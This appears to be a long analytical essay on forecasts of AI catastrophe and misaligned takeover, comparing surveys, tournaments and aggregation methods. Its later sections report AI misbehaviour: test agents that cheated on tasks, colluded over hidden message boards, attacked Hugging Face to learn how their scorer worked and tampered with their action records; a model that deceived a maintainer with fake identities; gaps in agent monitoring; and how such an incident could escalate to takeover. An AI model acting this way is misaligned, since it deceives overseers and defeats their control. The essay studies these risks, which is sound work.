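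Questions that count deaths, such as whether AI will kill 10% of humanity, include deaths from human misuse of AI and leave out takeovers that kill fewer people. Optimists and pessimists who answered this question agreed in their written reasons that faster AI progress gives governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective laws before one that large occurred.

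The panel thought smaller disasters were likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. So superforecasters' low estimates for the later steps of Carlsmith's argument don't seem to come from a general belief that AI is harmless.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also sets a low bar for catastrophe. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 AI risks in three rounds. They gave 18 of them a more than 10% chance each of a catastrophic outcome within five years if nothing changed. A million deaths could count as catastrophic, but so could losses of over $100 billion, less than the cost of Hurricane Katrina. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reported the result as a single 10% chance of catastrophic harm, shortly after quoting a 10% chance that AI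 kills everyone, which is a very different event.

People who work on existential risk gave much higher numbers in a February 2026 survey before that year's Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leaders in the field. Attendees estimated the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and nine people said 70% or more.

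The summit's 25% figure is not an estimate of misaligned AI takeover, because the question doesn't mention AI and attendees understood "disempowerment" differently. One attendee put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another counted only futures in which few or no human values survive. Some may have included a permanent dictatorship by people who control AI, since that was the danger attendees most wanted to put more resources into addressing.

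AI Impacts, a research organisation, surveys a much broader group. It published its fourth survey of AI researchers in September 2026, but had collected the answers in December 2024. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the organisers emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. They received 2,052 replies, about 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake.

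In one question, researchers estimated the chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. The question is closer to takeover than a count of deaths is, but it has no deadline and doesn't require misalignment, so a person could answer 10% and still think takeover before 2030 almost impossible.

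Of the same researchers, 83% thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Portfolio also cites a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main worry. These results are consistent with the 10% estimate, because someone can give a disaster a one in ten chance and still worry more about problems they consider almost certain.

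### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, was FRI's most elaborate attempt to get people with different views to persuade each other. About half of its 169 forecasters were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on various threats to humanity. Over four stages, they discussed their forecasts in teams, revised them and wrote down their reasons. FRI gave prizes for good explanations.

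The institute couldn't pay people for accuracy about 2100, so for dates after 2030 it used "reciprocal scoring". Forecasters gave their own probability and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say. Forecasters scored higher the closer these predictions were to what the others said.

The tournament and the 2026 panel both defined catastrophe as the death of over 10% of humanity within five years, so their results can be compared. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, gives medians for 88 superforecasters and 30 AI experts.

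| Median forecast of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Experts, 2026, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The superforecasters' forecasts in 2022 resemble those experts gave in 2026 when imagining slow AI progress, and the AI experts' forecasts in 2022 resemble those given when imagining rapid progress. This suggests that the two groups in the 2022 tournament may have disagreed mainly about how fast AI would improve. But the resemblance could be a coincidence, and a survey after the tournament shows that differing expectations about speed explain only part of the gap.

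That survey asked about extinction. Without any assumption about AGI, the superforecasters who answered gave a median probability of 0.225% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the AI experts gave 2%, about nine times as much. When both groups assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070, the medians rose to 1% and 6%, a sixfold difference. Under the same assumption but with a deadline of 2200, they were 3% and 7%. Much of the remaining disagreement therefore seems to be about how long extinction would take after AGI arrived. Only 21 to 23 AI experts answered these questions, so the exact ratios are unreliable.

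The deadline also matters in the main results, where experts and superforecasters differed by a larger factor for 2030 than for 2100. The experts' probability of catastrophe by 2100 was almost six times the superforecasters', and for catastrophe by 2030 it was 35 times as high. For extinction by 2030, the experts' median was 0.02% and the superforecasters' was 0.0001%, a factor of 200. A group that thinks AI will be dangerous eventually can still regard the next few years as safe.

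Months of discussion did not close the gap between the superforecasters and the experts. The superforecasters predicted the experts' answers about as well as the experts themselves did, so the disagreement was not simply due to ignorance of what the experts believed.

The teams' written arguments, which no experiment in 2022 could settle, help explain why. Sceptics said that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, because millions of people live in remote places and an AI would gain little by hunting them down. Others replied that an AI could use engineered viruses, nuclear weapons or technologies not yet invented, and might need to succeed only once. Sceptics expected people to keep AI away from critical systems, while their opponents expected them to hand over control for efficiency.

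Neither the experts nor the superforecasters had a strong reason to defer to the other group. The experts knew more about AI, and the superforecasters had better records on political and economic questions, mostly short-range ones. There was little evidence about which kind of skill matters more for a forecast about 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together a smaller group of people who disagreed about AI risk, and reported that neither side moved much towards the other.

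The people who predicted others' answers best were less worried. Among the top fifth of AI experts by reciprocal score, the median forecast for AI catastrophe by 2100 was 3%, compared with 12% for AI experts overall. For extinction, it was 0.24%, compared with 3%. If people who are good at predicting opinions are also good at predicting events, the lower numbers deserve more weight. However, that top fifth contained only five experts. The superforecasters also scored higher because they were better at predicting one another's answers. They are a small social group who have often discussed forecasts together, so they may simply have known one another's views.

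The superforecasters did not dismiss the risk from AI, despite their low estimates. When asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among ways of reducing existential risk, they gave AI the largest share, even though they thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was almost twice as likely as one from AI.

### Samotsvety's forecast of takeover

The published group forecast closest to the question of misaligned takeover comes from Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with strong track records. Lifland, one of its founders, surveyed eleven members in 2022. Their combined probability of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 was 25%, and individual answers ranged from 3% to 91.5%. The question assumed that no other catastrophe would happen before the kind of system in Carlsmith's argument existed.

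Samotsvety had recruited some members through friends, and many were already closely involved in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to help others and has come to treat AI as a major threat. Lifland therefore calculated a separate figure for the five who had not been highly engaged in the movement before joining. It was 14%, so the other six must have averaged well above 25%. Several of the five had become more involved since joining, so they were not fully independent of the movement.

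A reader asked why the 25% was about ten times the Metaculus estimate of 2–2.5%. Lifland answered that Metaculus rewards shallow forecasts on many questions. He guessed that fewer than a fifth of its AI forecasters had done as much work as reading Carlsmith's report, which Samotsvety had discussed section by section over several weeks. Metaculus is also open to anyone, whereas Samotsvety had selected people for their accuracy. Someone else mentioned an old joke that nobody loses points for being wrong about the end of the world. Another reader pointed out that Lifland's own record was about as good as the Metaculus crowd's, even though he had spread his effort over many questions, so a group of similar people should do better than the crowd.

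A forecasting team's record on ordinary questions is only indirect evidence about takeover. As examples of Samotsvety's skill, Lifland recalled giving a 55% chance that Russia would not invade Ukraine when superforecasters gave 84%, and noticing that superforecasters underestimated a wave of Covid-19. A critic replied that anyone can find a few bad forecasts by a good group, and that a fair comparison would use questions chosen in advance. Studying the argument for takeover carefully doesn't guarantee a high estimate. Good Judgment's superforecasters also discussed Carlsmith's premises, and their median for catastrophe was 1%.

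Much of the tenfold gap may have nothing to do with skill. The reader took the Metaculus figure from the Ragnarök series, which measures deaths, while Samotsvety's event includes takeovers that leave people alive. Greenblatt has estimated that human extinction is around 25% likely if AI takes over. On that assumption, Samotsvety's forecast implies an extinction risk of

25% × 25% = 6.25%,

which is about three times the Metaculus figure. For the five members who were not previously engaged effective altruists, the result is 14% × 25% = 3.5%, less than twice the Metaculus figure. Greenblatt's estimate is one person's, and Samotsvety's members may not share it. But the comparison shows that two groups could differ by a factor of ten in their headline numbers while agreeing fairly closely about the danger.

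### What individuals said in 2026

In September 2026, several AI researchers gave probabilities, usually for extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on X that he saw a greater than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade. According to the Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*, he called this his personal view and said that the risk from current models was low. That same week, Geoffrey Hinton told BBC Newsnight that 10% for this event "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", but International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) also quotes him as saying that nobody knows how to estimate it. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews published soon afterwards by the nonprofit Palisade Research. Geoffrey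 Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance of extinction to a coin flip, though *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that his cited statement gave no time horizon. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance at 10% or more, which he called absurdly high. Kokotajlo warned in his Palisade interview that nobody would be likely to control a superintelligence, but SMARTmania gives no probability from him. *Will AI kill us all* also relays a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put extinction within three years at 70% if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gave an estimate for takeover of about 35% within ten years in an online discussion in 2026. Some sceptics give no probability, including LeCun, who dismissed the risk as "preposterously ridiculous". An older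 sceptical estimate, which Hadshar attributes to Fodor, puts the chance of AI extinction by 2120 at 0.0005%.

Hubinger's 10% and Shlegeris's 35% may reflect about the same degree of worry. Greenblatt puts the chance of extinction after a takeover at 25%, and Shlegeris says he mostly agrees. Multiplying that by Shlegeris's 35% chance of takeover gives about a 9% chance of extinction. The chance of extinction within the decade would be lower, because Greenblatt's figure covers the 300 years after a takeover.

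### Turning many answers into one

Survey organisers usually publish a single number, which they can calculate in several ways. Suppose three people put the chance of takeover at 1%, 5% and 50%. The mean is 18.7% and the median, the middle answer, is 5%. A third option is the geometric mean of the odds. The odds here are 1 to 99, 1 to 19 and 1 to 1, and their product is 1/1,881. The cube root of that is about 1/12.3, which is equivalent to a probability of 7.5%.

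Changing one answer shows how differently the three methods behave.

| Answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 5%, 50% | 18.7% | 5% | 7.5% |
| 1%, 5%, 95% | 33.7% | 5% | 17.8% |
| 0.001%, 5%, 50% | 18.3% | 5% | 0.8% |

The mean rises sharply when the most worried person becomes almost certain, but it hardly changes when the least worried person moves from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The geometric mean changes a lot in both cases. Neither change affects the median, which limits the effect of careless answers but also discards any knowledge that the people at the extremes have.

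FRI reports medians for the tournament. Lifland dropped the highest and lowest Samotsvety answers, then took the geometric mean of the odds of the remaining nine. His 25% and FRI's medians therefore come from different methods as well as different groups. The method can change the result, as in AI Impacts' latest survey, where the median was 10% and the mean was 18.3%.

As with reference classes, taking the mean makes sense for someone who thinks each answer is equally likely to be right. That assumption is hard to accept when respondents differ widely in how much they know. Lifland gives little weight to surveys of AI researchers because he thinks most of them have not thought much about very powerful AI. He gives the most weight to a few individuals with good judgment who have studied the question for a long time, then to Samotsvety, then to superforecasters. Such weights depend on the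 judgment of the person who chooses them, and Lifland admits that he is biased about Samotsvety.

A single number also hides how much people disagree. In AI Impacts' survey, a quarter of the researchers gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more. Hanania concludes from these figures, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, that the field can't agree on anything. A larger sample would measure this disagreement more precisely but wouldn't reduce it. The experts are also unsure of their own answers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the total variation across the panel's questions came from disagreement between experts, and about half from uncertainty within each expert's forecasts.

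### Who answers

People who think AI is dangerous are more likely to work on AI risk, attend a summit about it and agree to an interview. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that they are not representative, with safety staff overrepresented. One critic of the summit survey thought the guests represented perhaps 30% of current thinking about existential risk. Another complained that groups were missing, including some of the most pessimistic, such as people around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and campaigners for a pause. An attendee replied that about half of the groups on that critic's list were decently represented. Selection probably raised the summit's median overall, but inviting more of the missing groups might not have lowered it.

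AI Impacts' survey reduces this problem by inviting everyone who published at the chosen venues and whose address the organisers could find. The remaining danger is that worried researchers reply more often. In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), which presents the 2023 results, Christiano considered what would happen if they were three times as likely to reply. If *s* is the true share of researchers who give at least 10%, their share of the replies is then

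3*s* / (1 + 2*s*).

The latest survey found a share of 51%, so *s* would be about 26%. The true median would then be below 10%, but about a quarter of the field would still see a substantial risk.

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, doubts that the bias is this large. In a reply to critics of the 2023 round, she writes that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end. If questions about extinction had driven sceptics away, more people should have stopped partway. She also found that respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5%, the same as respondents overall.

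This is good evidence that committed campaigners did not produce the 2023 median, but it also shows that people who had barely considered the subject gave the same answer as those who had. Critics can reasonably question how much that answer is worth. Grace calls the numbers rough estimates. She thinks they are mainly useful for disproving the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried.

Her checks also apply to a survey with a 15% response rate, and the latest one had 10%. Its organisers think it probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the venues it samples from. These researchers know the newest systems best but may have financial reasons to play down the danger, so their absence could bias the result in either direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may also overrepresent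 researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential. Such people might expect AGI early and still think it safe.

### How the question is worded

Small changes in a question's wording can change the answers a lot. When AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, the researchers it surveyed gave a 50% chance by 2042. When it asked when every occupation would be fully automatable, they gave a 50% chance by 2098. The second date is 56 years later, even though machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. A forecaster who took AGI dates from this survey could get very different chances of takeover before 2050, depending on which question they used.

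Answers about extinction were more stable. AI Impacts randomly gave respondents one of three versions of the question, one of which asked only about the next hundred years. In the 2023 survey, Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and their colleagues found that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave extinction at least a 10% chance, depending on the version. Some critics object to all three versions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* faults the framing of the question and reports the complaint that speculation about the far future distracts from present harms such as discrimination.

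Many people are also bad at expressing very small probabilities. In research connected with the 2022 tournament, the public's median estimate of existential risk was 5% in one version of the question and 1 in 15 million in another. One version asked for percentages and the other for odds, and they showed different example probabilities. A person who thinks extinction is very unlikely might write 1% or 5% because these look like small numbers. Experts may do this less often, but they can't distinguish 1 in 200 from 1 in 200,000 in a survey that asks for whole percentages.

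Journalists can change a forecast's deadline when they report it. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) correctly reported Hubinger's estimate as over 10% within the next decade, but the summary above the article gave the period as "this decade". At a constant hazard rate, a 10% risk over ten years implies a risk of about 4.4% by the end of 2030. The summary therefore overstates the risk by that date by more than a factor of two, and by more if the hazard rate rises over time.

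### Answers that share a source

Agreement between forecasters is stronger evidence if they reached their answers independently, but the answers alone don't show whether they did. Suppose two people both start from a 5% chance of takeover, or odds of 1 to 19. Each then learns something that is four times as likely if a takeover is coming as if it isn't. Evidence of that strength multiplies the odds by 4, which raises their estimate to 4 to 19, or 17%. If they learned two unrelated things, someone combining their knowledge should multiply the original odds by 4 twice, which gives 16 to 19, or 46%. If they read the same report, the combined estimate should stay at 17%.

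Forecasts of AI risk share many sources. Most Samotsvety members had at least read Carlsmith's report, and summit attendees could read one another's memos before filling in the survey. AI Impacts links to its earlier surveys in its invitations. The organisers of the 2022 tournament gave forecasters a list of seven previous estimates of AI risk, and a critic noticed that four of them were exactly 5%. The list may have pulled forecasters' answers towards 5%.

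Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, posed AI Impacts' question to 241 language models from 33 developers, five times each, and compared their answers with AI researchers'. The models' estimate of 10% matches the researchers' latest median. Kauk doesn't treat this as confirmation, because the models probably learned from published surveys and their developers' training choices also shape their answers. Treating the models as 241 additional experts would mostly double-count the earlier surveys.

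People also echo published numbers, though nobody has measured how much. Hubinger, Hinton, Nanda and the median AI researcher all gave figures of 10% or slightly more. This agreement would mean more if the estimates were clearly independent, but 10% is a convenient round number, and Hinton called it only "not unreasonable" in the same week that Hubinger's post made headlines.

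## What AI systems' behaviour and abilities show

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. AI Impacts, the Forecasting Research Institute and the summit's organisers had already collected their answers by then. The attack and later disclosures by AI companies give forecasters new evidence on whether AI systems would seek control, whether they could keep it, how soon they might be capable of it, and whether people would stop them.

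### Would AI systems seek control?

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hacking test in which OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some of which joined an attack on Hugging Face. The three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying the attack. Each agent in the test had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in worked. OpenAI had unintentionally given some agents impossible tasks, and these agents looked for ways to cheat. Although OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, roughly 1,200 found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over about five days, and around 700 of them joined the attack.

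The agents' motive seems to have been narrow. Within hours, they worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks, but they believed that an automated scorer would check how they had got them. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. In the investigators' sample, at least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions. About 7% did tamper with it, though only in small tests as far as the investigators could see. The agents that explained why said they wanted to fool the scorer, not people.

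The agents also knew that the attack was wrong, since they described it in their written reasoning as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group and because they tended to help their "peers". Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part. At least one refused because it considered the attack malicious. Some agents gave up their own chance of a passing score to run risky experiments for the others, sometimes after agents acting as recruiters pressured them. This is evidence against the idea that many separate AI systems would fail to cooperate against their developer's wishes.

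The 90% is not the chance that an AI agent will attack a company given the opportunity. The 700 attackers were at most a few per cent of the agents OpenAI launched. The agents that found the message board were often already looking for ways to cheat, and the main model involved was an internal one that OpenAI calls "highly persistent". But most of the other agents never saw the board, so their absence from the attack doesn't show that they would have refused to join.

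A takeover forecast depends on whether such agents would do something much worse in other circumstances. The investigators did not study this, or how training had produced the behaviour, because both fell outside the questions they had agreed on with OpenAI. They also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

Paul Christiano thinks the incident in OpenAI's test followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover. The agents ended up in control of the computers that ran their own evaluation. According to Christiano and Wiblin's summary of his lectures, the attack differed from a takeover attempt mainly in that the agents did not see humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. In the same summary, Christiano argues that current training produces models that want high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate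 people to get them. Penalties sometimes teach the models to cheat more cleverly.

These are large omissions, and much of the disagreement about the incident is over whether more capable agents would do what was missing here. Christiano said on a podcast that humanity might struggle to recover from a similar incident with a far more powerful model. In a commentary on that podcast, thezvi describes how such an incident could escalate. An agent with a hard enough task does best by taking over the grading. If people would object, it has a reason to hide what it has done, perhaps by compromising the whole company, and then a reason to stop anyone outside from reversing it. The commentary also gives several ways this might not happen. An agent that has secured its score might want nothing more, or might decide that further steps are too risky, and people might notice while the damage is still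 easy to repair.

How much the attack should change a forecast depends on its likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more probable such an attack is if a takeover is coming than if it isn't. Forecasters who think careless testing of persistent agents would produce such attacks in either case should barely change their estimate, while those who had assumed that AI agents would not knowingly break rules on this scale should change theirs more.

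According to a summary published with Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an article on a little-known news site, Anthropic has disclosed that its model Claude Mythos 5 deceived a human in another test, run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The model created fake identities to pressure the real maintainer of a software project into approving malicious code. The institute says it has found no evidence of real-world harm. Deceiving one person is far from fighting humanity for control, but the model did treat a human as an obstacle.

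Other evidence is more reassuring. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document it published with the model in September 2026, rates the risk from misalignment as "low". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but it covers only the risks of automating AI research. These ratings apply to existing models, so a person can accept them and still expect great danger later, as Hubinger does.

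In an August 2026 study, automated researchers mitigated ten alignment failures. If AI systems can do this kind of work reliably, safety research might speed up along with the rest of AI research, and Carlsmith's figure for alignment difficulty should fall. But researchers can confirm a fix only if they can detect the failure, which may be getting harder. In METR's *Notes* in November, Girit, Hariharan and Shor reported using AI agents to explore 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap. This makes good behaviour in alignment tests weaker evidence of alignment, though it doesn't show that the models behave well only when they recognise such a test. The Hugging Face attack began in a capability test, which measured hacking ability.

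### Could they keep control?

The agents ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July and began to move further into its systems. Around the start of 12 July, a large share of them stopped running, including every central coordinator that Wijk and colleagues identified. The investigators don't know why, but this had slowed the attack by the time Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July.

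In a takeover, AI systems would have to keep operating after people tried to stop them. They would need computers that people could not switch off, copies of themselves on those computers, and a supply of electricity and spare parts. The Hugging Face agents depended on OpenAI for the computers they ran on. But losing access to Hugging Face did not end the whole incident. OpenAI has said the agents' compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July, a period the investigators did not examine.

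The agents were more capable as a group than any of them alone. The investigators judged that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. One agent assigned hundreds of tasks, other agents delegated parts of them, and the group developed rules for sharing its tools. A test that gives one agent one task may therefore underestimate what a thousand copies could do together.

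Hundreds of agents also spent days trying to defeat a check that OpenAI had never set up, a mistake that a competent conspiracy would have avoided. They could probably have passed by handing in the flags they had already worked out. They found no general way past the scorer during the period that the investigators studied. An AI system trying to overpower a government would have to judge its opponents much better. Future systems may do so, in which case the attack would be a poor guide to their limits.

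AI systems could keep control more easily if nobody noticed they had it. METR and Redwood Research, in a separate three-week exercise at OpenAI, found vulnerabilities in the system that the company used up to 21 July to monitor its internal agents. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this. The exercise shows that the monitoring had gaps, but not that an AI agent would have found and used them.

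According to the Los Angeles Times, optimists think even a very strong AI would need humans to build and operate things in the real world, which would make the most dangerous takeover attempts easy to stop. Christiano makes the opposite case in his second lecture. He discusses the advantages that AI systems might gain in hacking, politics and persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons, and argues that shutting them down would be harder than it sounds. The attack in July supports his view on hacking but provides little evidence about robots or weapons, where forecasters still have to rely mostly on argument.

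Christiano also worries that someone could steal a trained model's files. Its developer could then no longer switch off every copy, even if the model had never escaped by itself, and a company that had paused because its model was dangerous might find the same model running elsewhere. Thezvi thinks a model that runs on a large share of the world's cloud computers cannot be protected from a hostile state, and that protecting one kept inside the company is only somewhat more feasible. The theft would not amount to an AI takeover if the thief kept control of the stolen copy, but it would remove one way of preventing a takeover.

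### How soon?

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to measure whether AI was speeding up AI research there. They reviewed internal data and held about fifteen interviews. Their main conclusion was that the company was improving its models roughly twice as fast as before. This conclusion had already led the AI Futures Project to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

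The public part of the evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's estimate that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Bot Mutiny, other reasonable ways of analysing the data give between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, it got 1.4. METR's possible explanations for this lower figure are that Anthropic's earlier numbers were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

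A forecaster can convert such a speed into time before a deadline. If progress continues at *r* times the old pace, three calendar years contain 3*r* years of progress at the old pace. Across METR's range of 1.3 to 3, three years could contain

- 3 × 1.3 = 3.9 years of old-pace progress at the low end,
- 3 × 2 = 6 years at the central estimate,
- 3 × 3 = 9 years at the high end.

A forecaster who thought in 2025 that AGI was five years of progress away would expect it within those three years under the central estimate but not under the low one. The choice between the two estimates would hardly matter for a 2050 deadline.

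The result changes even more if the pace keeps rising. Suppose faster AI research produces better AI, which speeds up research again, so that progress runs at 2, 4 and then 8 times the old pace in successive years. Three years would then bring as much progress as 14 years at the old pace. If the feedback were weak and the pace rose only from 2 to 2.2 and then 2.4 times, three years would bring 6.6 years' worth. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress within twelve months. But its understanding of these bottlenecks changed several times during the project, and it is not confident in this finding.

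Anthropic's staff reported much larger gains than the index shows. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what staff had said about Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the company.

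The answers could still be roughly right. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, and the tasks have to follow one another, the whole project speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

With *s* at 12, the project goes twice as fast if AI speeds up about 55% of the work. Even if AI did that 55% instantly, the project would go only 2.2 times as fast, because people would still be doing the other 45%. These shares are invented, but they show why it matters which work AI can take over. METR's interviewees said AI was helping people do research more than it was doing it alone, though there were signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger part. Strong feedback would require AI to take over much of what people still do.

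Anthropic's own earlier assessments were more cautious. In August it said that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled the pace, according to Benzinga (2026). It had become less confident of this because its tests could no longer measure improvements well. In September, the Opus 5.5 system card still reported no sustained doubling. These statements conflict with METR's less than they seem to. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, so if the pace doubled, AI would account for an increase from 1 to about 1.8. METR also had data from newer, unreleased models, which according to Infobae is why its estimate is higher than the 1.7 in the system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5.

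Other measures of AI's contribution have obvious faults. In May, METR (2026) judged that a survey of model use, which Anthropic had cited in an earlier risk report, provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers produced eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

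OpenAI's figures suggest a slower feedback loop. In November it published research on how much its models speed up AI research, with more detailed data than METR could release. Mother Jones reports that on a measure similar to METR's, OpenAI found only a small increase in its rate of progress, although many of its employees used AI resources worth tens of thousands of dollars a day. Critics of the idea of runaway progress also argue that recent gains came with huge increases in spending and computing power, which might not continue. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the past year's acceleration at Anthropic. But that finding covers only one company, and progress could still slow if the money ran out.

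Outsiders cannot check most of METR's case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR's researchers had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that publishing the details would be commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* also mentions some disagreement within METR's team.

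METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it depends on them for access. One member of the team received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. The direction of any bias from such ties is unclear. METR might soften an alarming conclusion to protect its future access, but a company about to go public might not object to a finding that its models are improving unusually fast.

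The 1.9 also comes only from well-specified tasks with answers that are easy to check. Running a company or overpowering a government is not such a task, and METR is uncertain how well results on the tested tasks reflect broader real-world ability. METR's later update on publicly available models is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), and its full title adds that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". Forecasters may therefore have to estimate the date of AGI from increasingly poor measurements just as the date becomes more important.

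### Would people stop them?

Carlsmith expected people to correct course once AI had done serious harm. OpenAI had a warning before the attack in July. According to the company's presentation, its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May. OpenAI either did not notice in time or noticed and still failed to prevent the attack.

OpenAI responded more strongly after the attack. It paused some of its training in August and again in September, and promised to monitor its agents more closely. In late September the Wall Street Journal reported that it had also shelved the planned release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. OpenAI was thus willing to slow down after a public failure, despite racing with its competitors. But it decided when to stop and will decide when to resume, and it did not have to overcome resistance from its own models to take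 any of these steps.

OpenAI also let outsiders investigate, about two weeks after the attack ended. Wijk and colleagues say it shared more than a thousand unredacted records and invited them back twice when they found gaps in the data. But it kept the right to redact their report. The investigators knew that a harsh report could discourage other companies from allowing outside investigations. They say this influenced some of their decisions about wording and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions.

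It was hard to decide whether Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI systems that speed up AI research. METR thinks it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed it. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, went further after reading the November report and wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". If people need months to agree on whether a threshold has been crossed, and AI is improving at twice its old speed, the models will have changed a great deal by the time anyone acts.

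In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the industry to improve its models more slowly. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed him, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, disagreed. Anthropic completed another training run in September or October. METR's comparison covers a year, most of it before Amodei's appeal, so it can't show whether Anthropic slowed down afterwards. METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped that check midway through the project, before METR had reached any conclusion.

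Governments have mostly relied on AI companies to cooperate. The White House accord that leading AI companies signed in September is voluntary. According to the Los Angeles Times, California has passed laws that set up a register of AI auditors and a framework for independent bodies to assess AI models. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on developing superintelligence until a federal regulator has safety rules in place. For now, organisations like METR can inspect the leading companies only if the companies allow it. Anthropic has said it is giving six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff, but it could presumably withdraw that access.

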